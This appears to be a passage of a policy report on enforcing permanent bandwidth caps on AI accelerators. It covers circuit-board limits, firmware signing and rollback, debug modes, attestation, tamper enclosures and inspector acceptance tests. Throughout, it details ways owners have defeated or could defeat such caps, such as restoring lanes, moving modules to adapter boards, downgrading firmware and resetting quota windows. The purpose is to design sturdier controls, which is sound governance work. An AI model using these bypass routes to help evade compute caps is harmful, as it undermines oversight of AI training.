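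The soldered network chip is the most useful of the five limits because it doesn't slow traffic between the accelerators. Suppose a server with eight H100s has a 1 Gb/s chip as its only external connection. Llama 3.1 405B fits in the accelerators' 640 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter and would take 54 minutes to load over that connection. Sending a full set of the model's 16-bit gradients would take 1.8 hours, which rules out ordinary training across servers but not training with DiLoCo.

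The hard part is ensuring that data has no other way out. The host processor has its own PCIe lanes, which must not lead to any usable connector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty. A drive slot with four PCIe 5.0 lanes can carry almost 16 GB/s, about 126 times as much as the soldered chip. A capped server could keep its drives, but they would also have to be soldered down so that an owner couldn't replace them with a network adapter.

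### Missing wires and missing parts

When a PCIe link starts, the controllers treat an unwired lane like a faulty one and use a smaller link width. Firmware configured for 16 lanes can't enable the missing ones, because the board has no wiring to carry their signals.

NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, is a well-documented example. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS* found that the card had the same type of die as the A100, on a nearly identical board. NVIDIA had restricted its PCIe connection to about 1 GB/s by leaving parts off the board, so that only four of the 16 lanes worked, and by setting a limit on the chip that held each lane to the slowest PCIe speed. The board also lacked the parts that NVLink needs.

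By August 2026, a software tool had removed the NVIDIA CMP 170HX's limits on memory and computing, but not the PCIe limit set by its circuit board. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* still listed the card's PCIe connection as four lanes wide.

Board limits of this kind have not held up as well against physical repair:

- Owners of other mining cards have reportedly restored missing lanes by repairing the board, according to niconiconi, which shows that a limit made by omitting parts is only as strong as the owner's reluctance to replace them.
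- A similar repair failed on another mining card, the CMP 50HX, and *Using a mining CMP as a gaming card is possible but* concludes that the chip itself must also have been limited.
- In November 2026 Kate (2026), a hardware blogger, restored both NVLink and faster PCIe on the CMP 170HX, which shows that one skilled person can defeat limits on the board and the die together.

The last case matters most for a permanent cap because the card's die is from the same family as the A100's. Newer accelerators may not have this weakness, but a manufacturer can't assume that a second limit on the die will make up for a weak one on the board.

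Designers can at least make repair harder. The mining cards still had the wires and were missing only small parts. If designers also left out the wires, an owner would have to add high-speed wiring to a finished board or replace the board.

Capped hardware also tends to be cheap, which gives people a reason to attack it. According to the forum thread, the CMP 170HX cost $200 before the software tool's release and $600 on release day. Digital Citizen later found some listed at $1,200 to $2,000.

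### Moving modules to another board

Repairing boards by hand takes time for every accelerator, but a replacement board has to be designed only once, and a factory can then make thousands of copies.

Hobbyists have run NVIDIA's V100 data-centre modules in desktop computers on third-party boards, which shows that these modules don't depend on the board they came with. The V100 is two generations older than the H100. In Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card*, the module and the adapter board cost about $100 each. *Hacking a Server Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* describes a similar project with a $250 module.

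The module format is available only to server manufacturers, according to a reply in *S.X.M/specifications*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum. That secrecy didn't stop bbenchoff, who worked out the V100 connector's layout without NVIDIA's documents and published a design for an adapter in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*.

Simple adapters like these hold one module and leave its NVLink connector unused. That may not matter much to an owner trying to get around a cap on outside traffic, because a full-speed PCIe connection is enough to reach a fast network card. Larger boards are also on sale, such as Alibaba's *V100 SXM2 4-Card GPU Baseboard*, which is advertised as having NVLink between four modules, although a seller's listing is weak evidence of how well it works.

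Newer modules are harder to move to another circuit board because they use more power and faster signals. *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs* (Zuhair) reported that an adapter for H100 modules had appeared online, but did not show one working.

Cost would probably not stop a large developer from getting around the cap. DeepSeek used 2,048 accelerators to train V3, and adapters for that many would cost about $200,000 at $100 each. If an H100 board cost twenty times as much per accelerator, the total would be about $4 million, while the accelerators themselves would cost about $40 million at $20,000 each. If the manufacturer also sells uncapped servers that use the same module, their baseboards will fit, and the owner might not need a custom board.

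### Binding an accelerator to one board

One defence is to make each accelerator work only on its own board. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar pairing. In its proposed design, called flexHEG, a factory would add a guarantee processor to each accelerator. The paper raises the risk that someone could divert accelerators before that step. A diverted accelerator would be useless if it could run only with one particular guarantee processor.

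The same idea could work for a whole board. The manufacturer would solder a security chip containing a secret key onto the board and set fuses in each accelerator to record the matching public key. At start-up, a circuit in each accelerator would use that public key to check the chip, just as it could check for an approved switch.

A key that works for only one board limits the damage from theft. Someone who extracted it could free only the eight accelerators paired with that board and would have to repeat the attack for every server.

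Binding makes repairs expensive, because one faulty board could make eight working accelerators, worth well over $100,000, unusable. The manufacturer could offer to pair them with a new board, but then attackers would target that service. The check also confirms only that the security chip is present, not that the wiring around it is unchanged, so the board needs physical protection as well.

### Enclosures

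A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator, for example by setting large numbers of fuses across the chip. Petrie and colleagues consider tamper evidence useful only where inspectors have access and misuse doesn't need to be prevented immediately. An exporter that can't inspect its chips after sale would therefore need the tamper-responsive kind.

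The system could also derive its key from the enclosure instead of storing it in the security chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes walls that contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties differ slightly from unit to unit. The system measures the mesh and calculates a key from it, so damaging the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks. If the key only unlocks firmware that every accelerator shares, one leaked copy of that firmware could be used to bypass the cap on all of them.

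*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers enclosures of every size from a single chip to an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator, but they are more likely to contain a part that needs repair, and an attacker who opens one gains more accelerators. Manufacturers could include spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay shut after a few failures. Using spares is easier in an NVL72 rack, where switches connect all the accelerators, than in Google's grid-shaped networks.

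The natural place for an enclosure that caps bandwidth is around a whole pod. All the fast connections would then be inside, and only power, cooling and one slow network cable would have to pass through the wall. An enclosure around a single accelerator would instead have to let through many delicate high-speed connections, a problem Petrie and colleagues raise.

Cooling is harder, since a B200 can give off 1,200 W of heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated that conducting the heat from a 700 W chip through 2 cm of copper would require a temperature difference of 42 °C. Alternatives include blowing air through metallised foam, which blocks any straight path for a tool, and transferring heat from a sealed liquid loop to a second loop outside.

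Tamper-responsive enclosures also need a battery to keep the sensors running when the server is unplugged. In the 2024 design, losing battery power sets off the tamper response, so a flat battery could destroy a working accelerator. Putting the battery outside the enclosure would at least let the owner replace it.

These protections may not stop a government. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* said that state attackers "can likely compromise" them, at an unknown cost per device. At that time, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest US security rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been defeated. These products protect small security processors, which produce far less heat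 than an AI accelerator.

The 2025 report gives these development times:

| Approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1–3 years, with 2–10 person-years of work |
| Complete flexHEG system added to existing designs | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward |
| FlexHEG hardware built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years until older accelerators are no longer useful for frontier training |

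A capped board in a sealed enclosure needs much less than a complete flexHEG system, because nothing inside has to analyse what the accelerators are computing. The first estimate is probably the closest guide to how long tamper evidence would take. Binding accelerators to their boards would take longer, because the check needs new circuits on the accelerator die.

### What inspectors would have to check

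The 2025 report notes that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argues that it would be difficult to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection.

Random checks make large-scale tampering risky. Suppose an owner has 10,000 capped servers and alters 100 of them to build an uncapped cluster of 800 accelerators. If inspectors open 300 servers at random and can recognise an altered board, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

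1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

With only ten altered servers, the chance falls to about 26%, but the owner would then have just 80 uncapped accelerators.

Inspectors would also have to count the accelerators and check their identities, because an owner could move the modules to new boards in another building and leave the original boards and wiring unaltered.

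## How easily firmware could lift each limit

A sealed enclosure can't protect a cap that the owner can lift by installing an update. Nearly every device that data crosses in an AI server runs firmware, and the owner normally installs the updates. NVIDIA's (2025) firmware guide for GB200 racks shows operators how to replace the firmware on the accelerators, NVLink switches, network cards and DPUs.

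Four questions show whether a cap would survive such updates:

- Where does the device store the limit?
- Who can write to that place?
- What checks a change before it takes effect?
- Can someone restore an older version that lacks the limit?

Anyone with root access can change the H100's NVLink bandwidth mode, so it is not a permanent cap. A rate wired into a circuit is permanent because nobody can overwrite it. Most proposed caps fall between these two, and how easily firmware could lift them depends on how the device checks its firmware.

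### Secure start-up and signing

To sign firmware, a manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the check fail.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how an H100 or newer accelerator uses signatures when it starts:

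1. A part of the die that nobody can modify, called the root of trust, starts first.
2. It checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the accelerator runs only firmware that passes.
3. Each layer of software that passes can then check the next one.
4. Hardware locks the loaded firmware against changes until the next reset.

NVIDIA added these protections over several generations. The V100 could authenticate its firmware. The next two generations, which include the A100, added defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it skip a check, and a way to revoke old firmware. The H100 added the root of trust on the die.

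According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the company's network cards reject new firmware unless it has a valid signature, is meant for the same model and is not on a list of forbidden versions. The model check should stop an owner from installing a fast card's firmware on a slow one.

None of these checks establishes that the firmware still enforces the cap.

### Going back to an older version

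If version 5 of a device's firmware enforces a cap and version 4 mistakenly doesn't, a signature check alone would accept either version, because the manufacturer signed both.

NVIDIA's *Bootloader Ratcheting* explains the usual solution. The chip keeps a minimum version number in fuses and won't run older firmware. Software can't reset a fuse, so the minimum can only rise. NVIDIA's tool for network cards displays the "security version" in the card's fuses and the one in the firmware file. A manufacturer can issue many releases with the same security version, and an owner can then switch freely among them.

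The forbidden list on network cards is more selective, since it can block one bad release without blocking the versions before and after it. But the list holds only 32 versions, according to NVIDIA's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files*. That may be too few for a cap meant to last for decades.

NVIDIA's policy on older versions varies by product:

- NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on H100-generation servers that use confidential computing, a set of features that hide a customer's data from the machine's operator.
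- NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set a similar minimum for a recent network card.
- NVIDIA's *Firmware Compatible Products* lists three releases that owners of the older ConnectX-7 card can upgrade from or downgrade to.
- NVIDIA's *Upgrading/Downgrading NVOS Image* (2025) treats a return to an older operating system as a normal procedure for NVLink switches. Administrators can also load a different version of the switch chip's firmware without changing the operating system, as NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware* explains.

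NVIDIA describes the downgrade as "not supported" for the first two products. That could mean that the hardware blocks it or only that NVIDIA won't help if it goes wrong, so a regulator would have to test whether the downgrade works.

Rollback protection is also limited because the minimum firmware version rises only on devices that receive the update. This matters more for a cap than for ordinary security, because the owner may not want the update. A bank wants the latest fix for its servers, but an owner who discovers that version 4 lifts the cap has a reason to stay on version 4, so someone other than the owner has to check which version is running.

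### Debug modes

Engineers examine faulty devices with tools that can switch off normal protections. One is JTAG, a standard port that gives access to a chip's internal circuits. Another is a debug token, a file that unlocks extra functions on a device.

NVIDIA's GB200 guide tells operators to remove a debug token after using it, and then to factory-reset the storage of the management controllers and host processors. This suggests that changes made during a debugging session can persist after the token is removed.

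Nertney and Mandakolathur write that H100 and newer accelerators disable the JTAG debug port in confidential mode. But the operator decides whether to turn that mode on, so a permanent cap would need protection in every mode. Designers could prevent any debug function, including the manufacturer's own, from changing the limiter's rate. They could also use a fuse to close the debug port before sale, although this would make faults in returned chips harder to diagnose.

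### Attestation

Remote attestation, which NVIDIA defines as "a cryptographic reporting of the security configuration of a device", lets an inspector check what a device is running. The inspector sends the device a random number. The device computes fingerprints of its firmware and settings and signs them together with the number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The inspector then compares the fingerprints with reference values from the manufacturer. Recent NVIDIA accelerators and network cards can do this, and NVIDIA's manual for NVLink switches also covers it.

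According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a ConnectX-7 card reports separate fingerprints for two stages of start-up code and for the code that runs afterwards. NVIDIA publishes reference values for all of these. Another fingerprint covers the fuses and the straps (board connections that select a setting), but NVIDIA publishes no reference value for it. An inspector could therefore identify the card's firmware but couldn't use the published values to confirm that a fuse held the right cap. Recording the fuse and strap fingerprint at the first inspection would at least let the inspector detect later changes.

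NVIDIA plans to add the status of debug tokens to the report. The status will show whether anyone has applied a token since the last reset, so an owner could still hide a token's use by resetting the card before an inspection.

Attestation is most useful against an owner who refuses updates, because it reveals the old firmware version. But it covers only the moment of the request, and an owner could restart the device with different firmware afterwards. Unannounced requests would make this riskier for the owner, as would requiring accelerators to check a fresh report from each other before they exchange data. Neither measure would help if the manufacturer had signed firmware that didn't enforce the cap, because the report would correctly show an approved version.

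### NVIDIA's cryptocurrency-mining limiter

That last problem has already occurred with the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card NVIDIA launched in February 2021. The card had a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers while miners were buying up the supply. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, the limiter relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's firmware).

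The mining limiter on NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 lasted less than a month. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that NVIDIA itself had released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiter's code. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA removed the file from its website, but copies had already spread and the driver had no expiry date. Before that release, installing an older driver would not have removed the limiter, because every earlier driver for the card contained it.

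The failure was only partial, because the driver ran on Windows while large mining operations preferred Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

NVIDIA's repair applied only to new cards. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that cards shipped from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver. NVIDIA didn't explain how, but Smith's educated guess was that a fuse ruled out older firmware, the newer firmware required a newer driver, and that driver applied the limit. NVIDIA gave the new cards no distinguishing label.

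The repaired driver also had a lower version number than the faulty one, because NVIDIA numbered its development branch separately. A rule that allowed only higher numbers would have accepted the faulty driver. A cap would need a separate counter for security fixes, like the one in NVIDIA's network cards.

In May 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock some of the limited cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Outsiders may therefore find a way past a limit even when the manufacturer makes no further mistakes.

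In October 2022, the month after Ethereum stopped using mining, NVIDIA released a driver that removed the limiter altogether and restored full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a closely related currency and measured a rise from 75 to 103 million calculations per second. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) described the change, which the release notes didn't mention, as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer found that motive implausible because mining had become unprofitable and few miners were left to buy the cards.

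The mining limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation, which is harder than a bandwidth cap's task of counting bytes. The workarounds that outsiders found are therefore weak evidence of how well a cap would hold. The mistaken release and the later removal are more relevant, because they had nothing to do with recognising mining and could happen to any limit in updatable code. Such a limit lasts only while every signed version contains it and the manufacturer still wants it.

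The removal also shows why manufacturers like updatable limits. A permanent limiter would have kept slowing these cards after it stopped serving any purpose.

### Whoever holds the key can lift the cap

Signing firmware moves the power to lift a cap from the owner to whoever holds the key, normally the manufacturer. Others may then pressure the manufacturer or try to steal the key.

Both dangers appeared in 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. According to Venafi, the group stole about a terabyte of data and threatened to release hardware files unless NVIDIA issued firmware that removed the mining limiter. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reported a similar threat. Venafi also described claims that criminals had used stolen NVIDIA certificates to sign malware. These reports don't show that anyone obtained the key for the cards'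 firmware, but a cap on AI training would attract much more capable thieves.

Commercial pressure to lift a cap can come from customers, or from a stock of capped chips that a rule change has made hard to sell, as with the A800 and H800. In an export scheme, the government that demanded the cap might welcome the chips being unlocked, but under a treaty unlocking them would be cheating. If the United States and China both agreed to cap their accelerators, China would have to consider whether the US government could order an American company to sign faster firmware in secret for American data centres.

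There are several ways to reduce this dependence on one company:

- **Require two signatures.** The chip could accept firmware only if the manufacturer and a regulator, or two rival governments, had both signed it. This resembles Lucid's suggestion of two limiters on one cable. Either party could then also block an urgent security fix.
- **Publish every signed version.** The chip could refuse firmware that didn't appear in a public log. Outsiders would learn that a new version existed, though they would still have to work out what it did.
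- **Destroy the key.** Nobody could then sign anything new, but any flaw in the last version would remain for the life of the hardware.

All three add mechanisms that could fail. A cap outside the firmware's control avoids the problem, because the key holder can't lift it by signing new firmware.

### Six kinds of limit, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the kinds of limit by how well they resist software and firmware changes.

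| Kind of limit | Where the limit is | Who can lift it without touching the hardware | What checks the change | Is an older version a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's setting | A configuration file or register | Anyone with administrator access | At most, a password | No, the owner doesn't need one |
| Driver rule | Software on the host | Anyone with a driver that lacks the rule | The device or operating system, if it checks signatures | Yes |
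| Signed firmware setting | Storage on the device | The key holder | The device at start-up | Yes, unless fuses set a minimum version |
| Fuse read by firmware | A fuse, which firmware applies | The key holder | The device at start-up | Yes, if older firmware ignores the fuse |
| Fuse acting directly on the circuit | A fuse | Nobody | Nothing needed | No |
| Missing circuit or wire | Nowhere, since there is no setting | Nobody | Nothing needed | No |

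The key holder can defeat both the third and fourth kinds, but the fuse still helps against accidents. If a manufacturer sells slow and fast models with separate firmware, a slow device that wrongly accepts the fast model's firmware can become a fast one. With a fuse, both models can run the same firmware, so a mix-up does no harm.

The largest step in difficulty is from the fourth kind of limit to the fifth, which doesn't depend on anyone's future decisions. The fifth kind is that hard to lift only if no software or test mode can overwrite the chip's working copy of the fuse values.

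The order would change if the table ranked resistance to physical attack. A missing wire on a circuit board is at the bottom of the table, but owners have restored missing connections on mining cards, which may well be easier than altering a fuse-controlled circuit inside a die.

### Every place compared

The next table applies the same questions to each place where a server could enforce a cap. "Signed firmware" means any version the device accepts, old or new.

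| Place and kind of limit | What can lift it | Traffic it misses | How finely it can be set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link controller, width or speed setting | An administrator's command | Other types of port | A few large steps, with a minimum of 250 MB/s on PCIe |
| Link controller, rate limiter set by firmware | Signed firmware | Any port outside the limiter | Almost any rate |
| Link controller, rate limiter set by fuses or a constant | A physical attack on the die | Any port outside the limiter | Almost any rate, fixed before sale |
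| Disabled links, firmware reads a fuse | Signed firmware that ignores the fuse | Remaining links, PCIe and network cards | One lane (12.5 GB/s on an H100) |
| Disabled links, gating fuse or no connection in the package | A physical attack, or moving the die to another package | Remaining links, PCIe and network cards | One lane |
| Switch, ports or partitions set in software | An administrator's command | PCIe and network cards | One link for speed, one accelerator for group size |
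| Switch, ports or partitions fixed in hardware | Another switch or direct cables, unless the accelerators refuse them | PCIe and network cards | One link for speed, one accelerator for group size |
| Network card built for a low speed | A faster card | Other cards and ports | Fixed Ethernet speeds, such as 10 Mb/s or 1 Gb/s |
| Fast network card with a lower setting | Host software, signed firmware or another card | Other cards and ports | The card's speeds, or finer steps for outgoing data |
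| DPU | Its administrator, signed firmware or another card | Other network cards, with about 87% of a GB300 tray's network bandwidth | Almost any rate |
| Device on the rack uplink | Control of the device, or another cable | Other cables and removable drives | Almost any rate |
| Circuit board, missing wires or narrow slots | Repair, or moving the accelerators to another board | Remaining connectors | One lane (3.9 GB/s for PCIe 5.0) |
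| Circuit board, soldered low-speed network chip | Moving the accelerators to another board | Slots, drive connectors and management ports | Fixed Ethernet speeds |

Firmware can't lift six of the thirteen limits. Three of these six are outside the accelerator, on a board or in a network card, where an owner with ordinary tools can replace the part. A fourth is in a switch, which is just as easy to replace unless the accelerator checks for it. An owner has to tamper with the expensive chip itself only for the remaining two, which are on the accelerator's die or package.

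An uplink device with no fast circuits would join the six, at the cost of a coarser choice of rates.

### Doubts about securing a chip against its owner

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) doubts that hardware controls on exported AI chips can hold. He compares them to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. In both cases the attacker has the device and can study it for as long as necessary. A manufacturer can't count on fixing a flaw later, because the attacker controls the chip. Rohlf therefore thinks such a mechanism must be "near perfect" to be worth having in the long term.

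The effort needed to repeat an attack matters most in this argument. If an attacker has to break each chip separately in a laboratory, a thousand chips take about a thousand times as much work as one. But a bug in their shared firmware could let the attacker remove the cap from all of them at once. Rohlf also points out that controls are useless if the adversary can buy equally powerful chips without them.

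Rohlf was writing about licensing proposals, in which a chip checks signed permissions and reports its use. That takes a lot of code, and code has bugs. A fixed-rate limiter needs no code, and the similar circuit that Ma and colleagues simulated is small enough for engineers to check exhaustively. Rohlf's objection is harder to answer for a cap that exempts traffic within a pod. If the accelerators have to recognise one another cryptographically, they need keys and probably firmware, which can also have bugs.

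Ansari proposes a lower standard: hardware that reveals tampering. This answers Rohlf's objection only if inspectors can examine the hardware, and they may never get to examine a chip exported to a hostile country.

Confidential computing is some evidence that a chip can resist the people who run it, since it protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud company. But Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. A cloud customer can also refuse to send data to a machine that fails attestation, whereas nobody using a capped cluster has a reason to complain if the cap disappears.

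*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that manufacturers could have commercial reasons to cooperate. Reliable controls might let them sell to more countries, or stop customers from building training clusters out of cheaper gaming cards. Such reasons can be temporary, though. NVIDIA dropped its mining limiter after about 20 months.

The same paper calls for strong privacy protection, since governments could use some hardware controls for surveillance. A fixed cap should worry owners less than a licensing system, because the cap reports nothing and nobody can use it to shut the chip down remotely.

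### An acceptance test

Before a regulator accepts a cap as permanent, inspectors should try to make it fail. They would need administrator access, their own measuring equipment, and receivers faster than the cap.

The test starts with a full reset, in which inspectors disconnect the power, restore the factory settings and remove any debug tokens. They then measure the speed. If the cap is still there, it doesn't depend on a setting that someone made for the inspection. A later command might still lift the cap, so the inspectors should also try every bandwidth setting in the manuals.

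Next, they repeat the measurement with every firmware version that the manufacturer lists as signed for the device, and with versions for faster models that share its circuits. If the speed changes between versions, firmware has some control over the cap. If the speed never changes, none of the tested versions lifts the cap. The test can't cover versions that the manufacturer leaves off the list or signs later. The driver that disabled the mining limiter included code meant for internal development, so the manufacturer might well have left it off such a list.

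A whole server is harder to test than one chip because many of its components have their own firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists more than ten, including the accelerators, two types of switch and the network adapters. In an example in NVIDIA's GB200 guide, one update takes 13 minutes. At that rate, if ten components had five signed versions each, changing one at a time would take 50 updates, or about 11 hours. Trying every combination would take 5<sup>10</sup> updates (almost 10 million), or about 240 years. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the components that data passes through on its way out of the server.

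For each version, the inspectors should load all ports at once. An H100 with a separate limiter on each port would pass a test of any single port, but could send far more than the cap in total. They should test each direction and include transfers started by a network card as well as by the accelerator. This shows whether the known ports share one allowance, but it can't reveal a port that nobody connected.

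The measurement has to last longer than the agreed averaging window. For a token bucket with rate *r* and burst allowance *b*, the inspectors leave the device idle until the bucket is full, then send as much data as they can for a time *t*. The total sent should never exceed *b* + *rt*.

Inspectors should also start measuring at different moments, in case the device resets its count at fixed times and can send one quota just before a reset and another just after. Under a cap of 125 MB/s averaged over a minute, an H100's network card could send both quotas, 15 GB in total, in 0.3 seconds. A measurement that always began at the reset would miss this. Inspectors should also cut the power partway through a measurement to check that restarting doesn't give the device a new quota.

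Even perfect measurements can't distinguish between a missing wire, a gating fuse and a fuse that firmware reads. To tell them apart, a laboratory has to open a few units and compare the die, package and board with the manufacturer's design documents. This can confirm that the sampled units contain the promised circuits, but it can't rule out an undiscovered design flaw and provides no direct evidence about unopened units.

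Sampling is particularly weak when one altered accelerator can carry traffic for its whole pod. Suppose an owner has 72,000 accelerators in pods of 72 and alters one in each of ten pods. That frees 720 accelerators, but inspectors who open 300 at random have only about a 4% chance of finding an altered one:

1 − (1 − 300/72,000)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.04

Measuring the traffic entering and leaving every pod would be much cheaper than opening that many chips. It would expose all ten altered accelerators, unless the owner could turn their limiters back on before the inspectors arrived.
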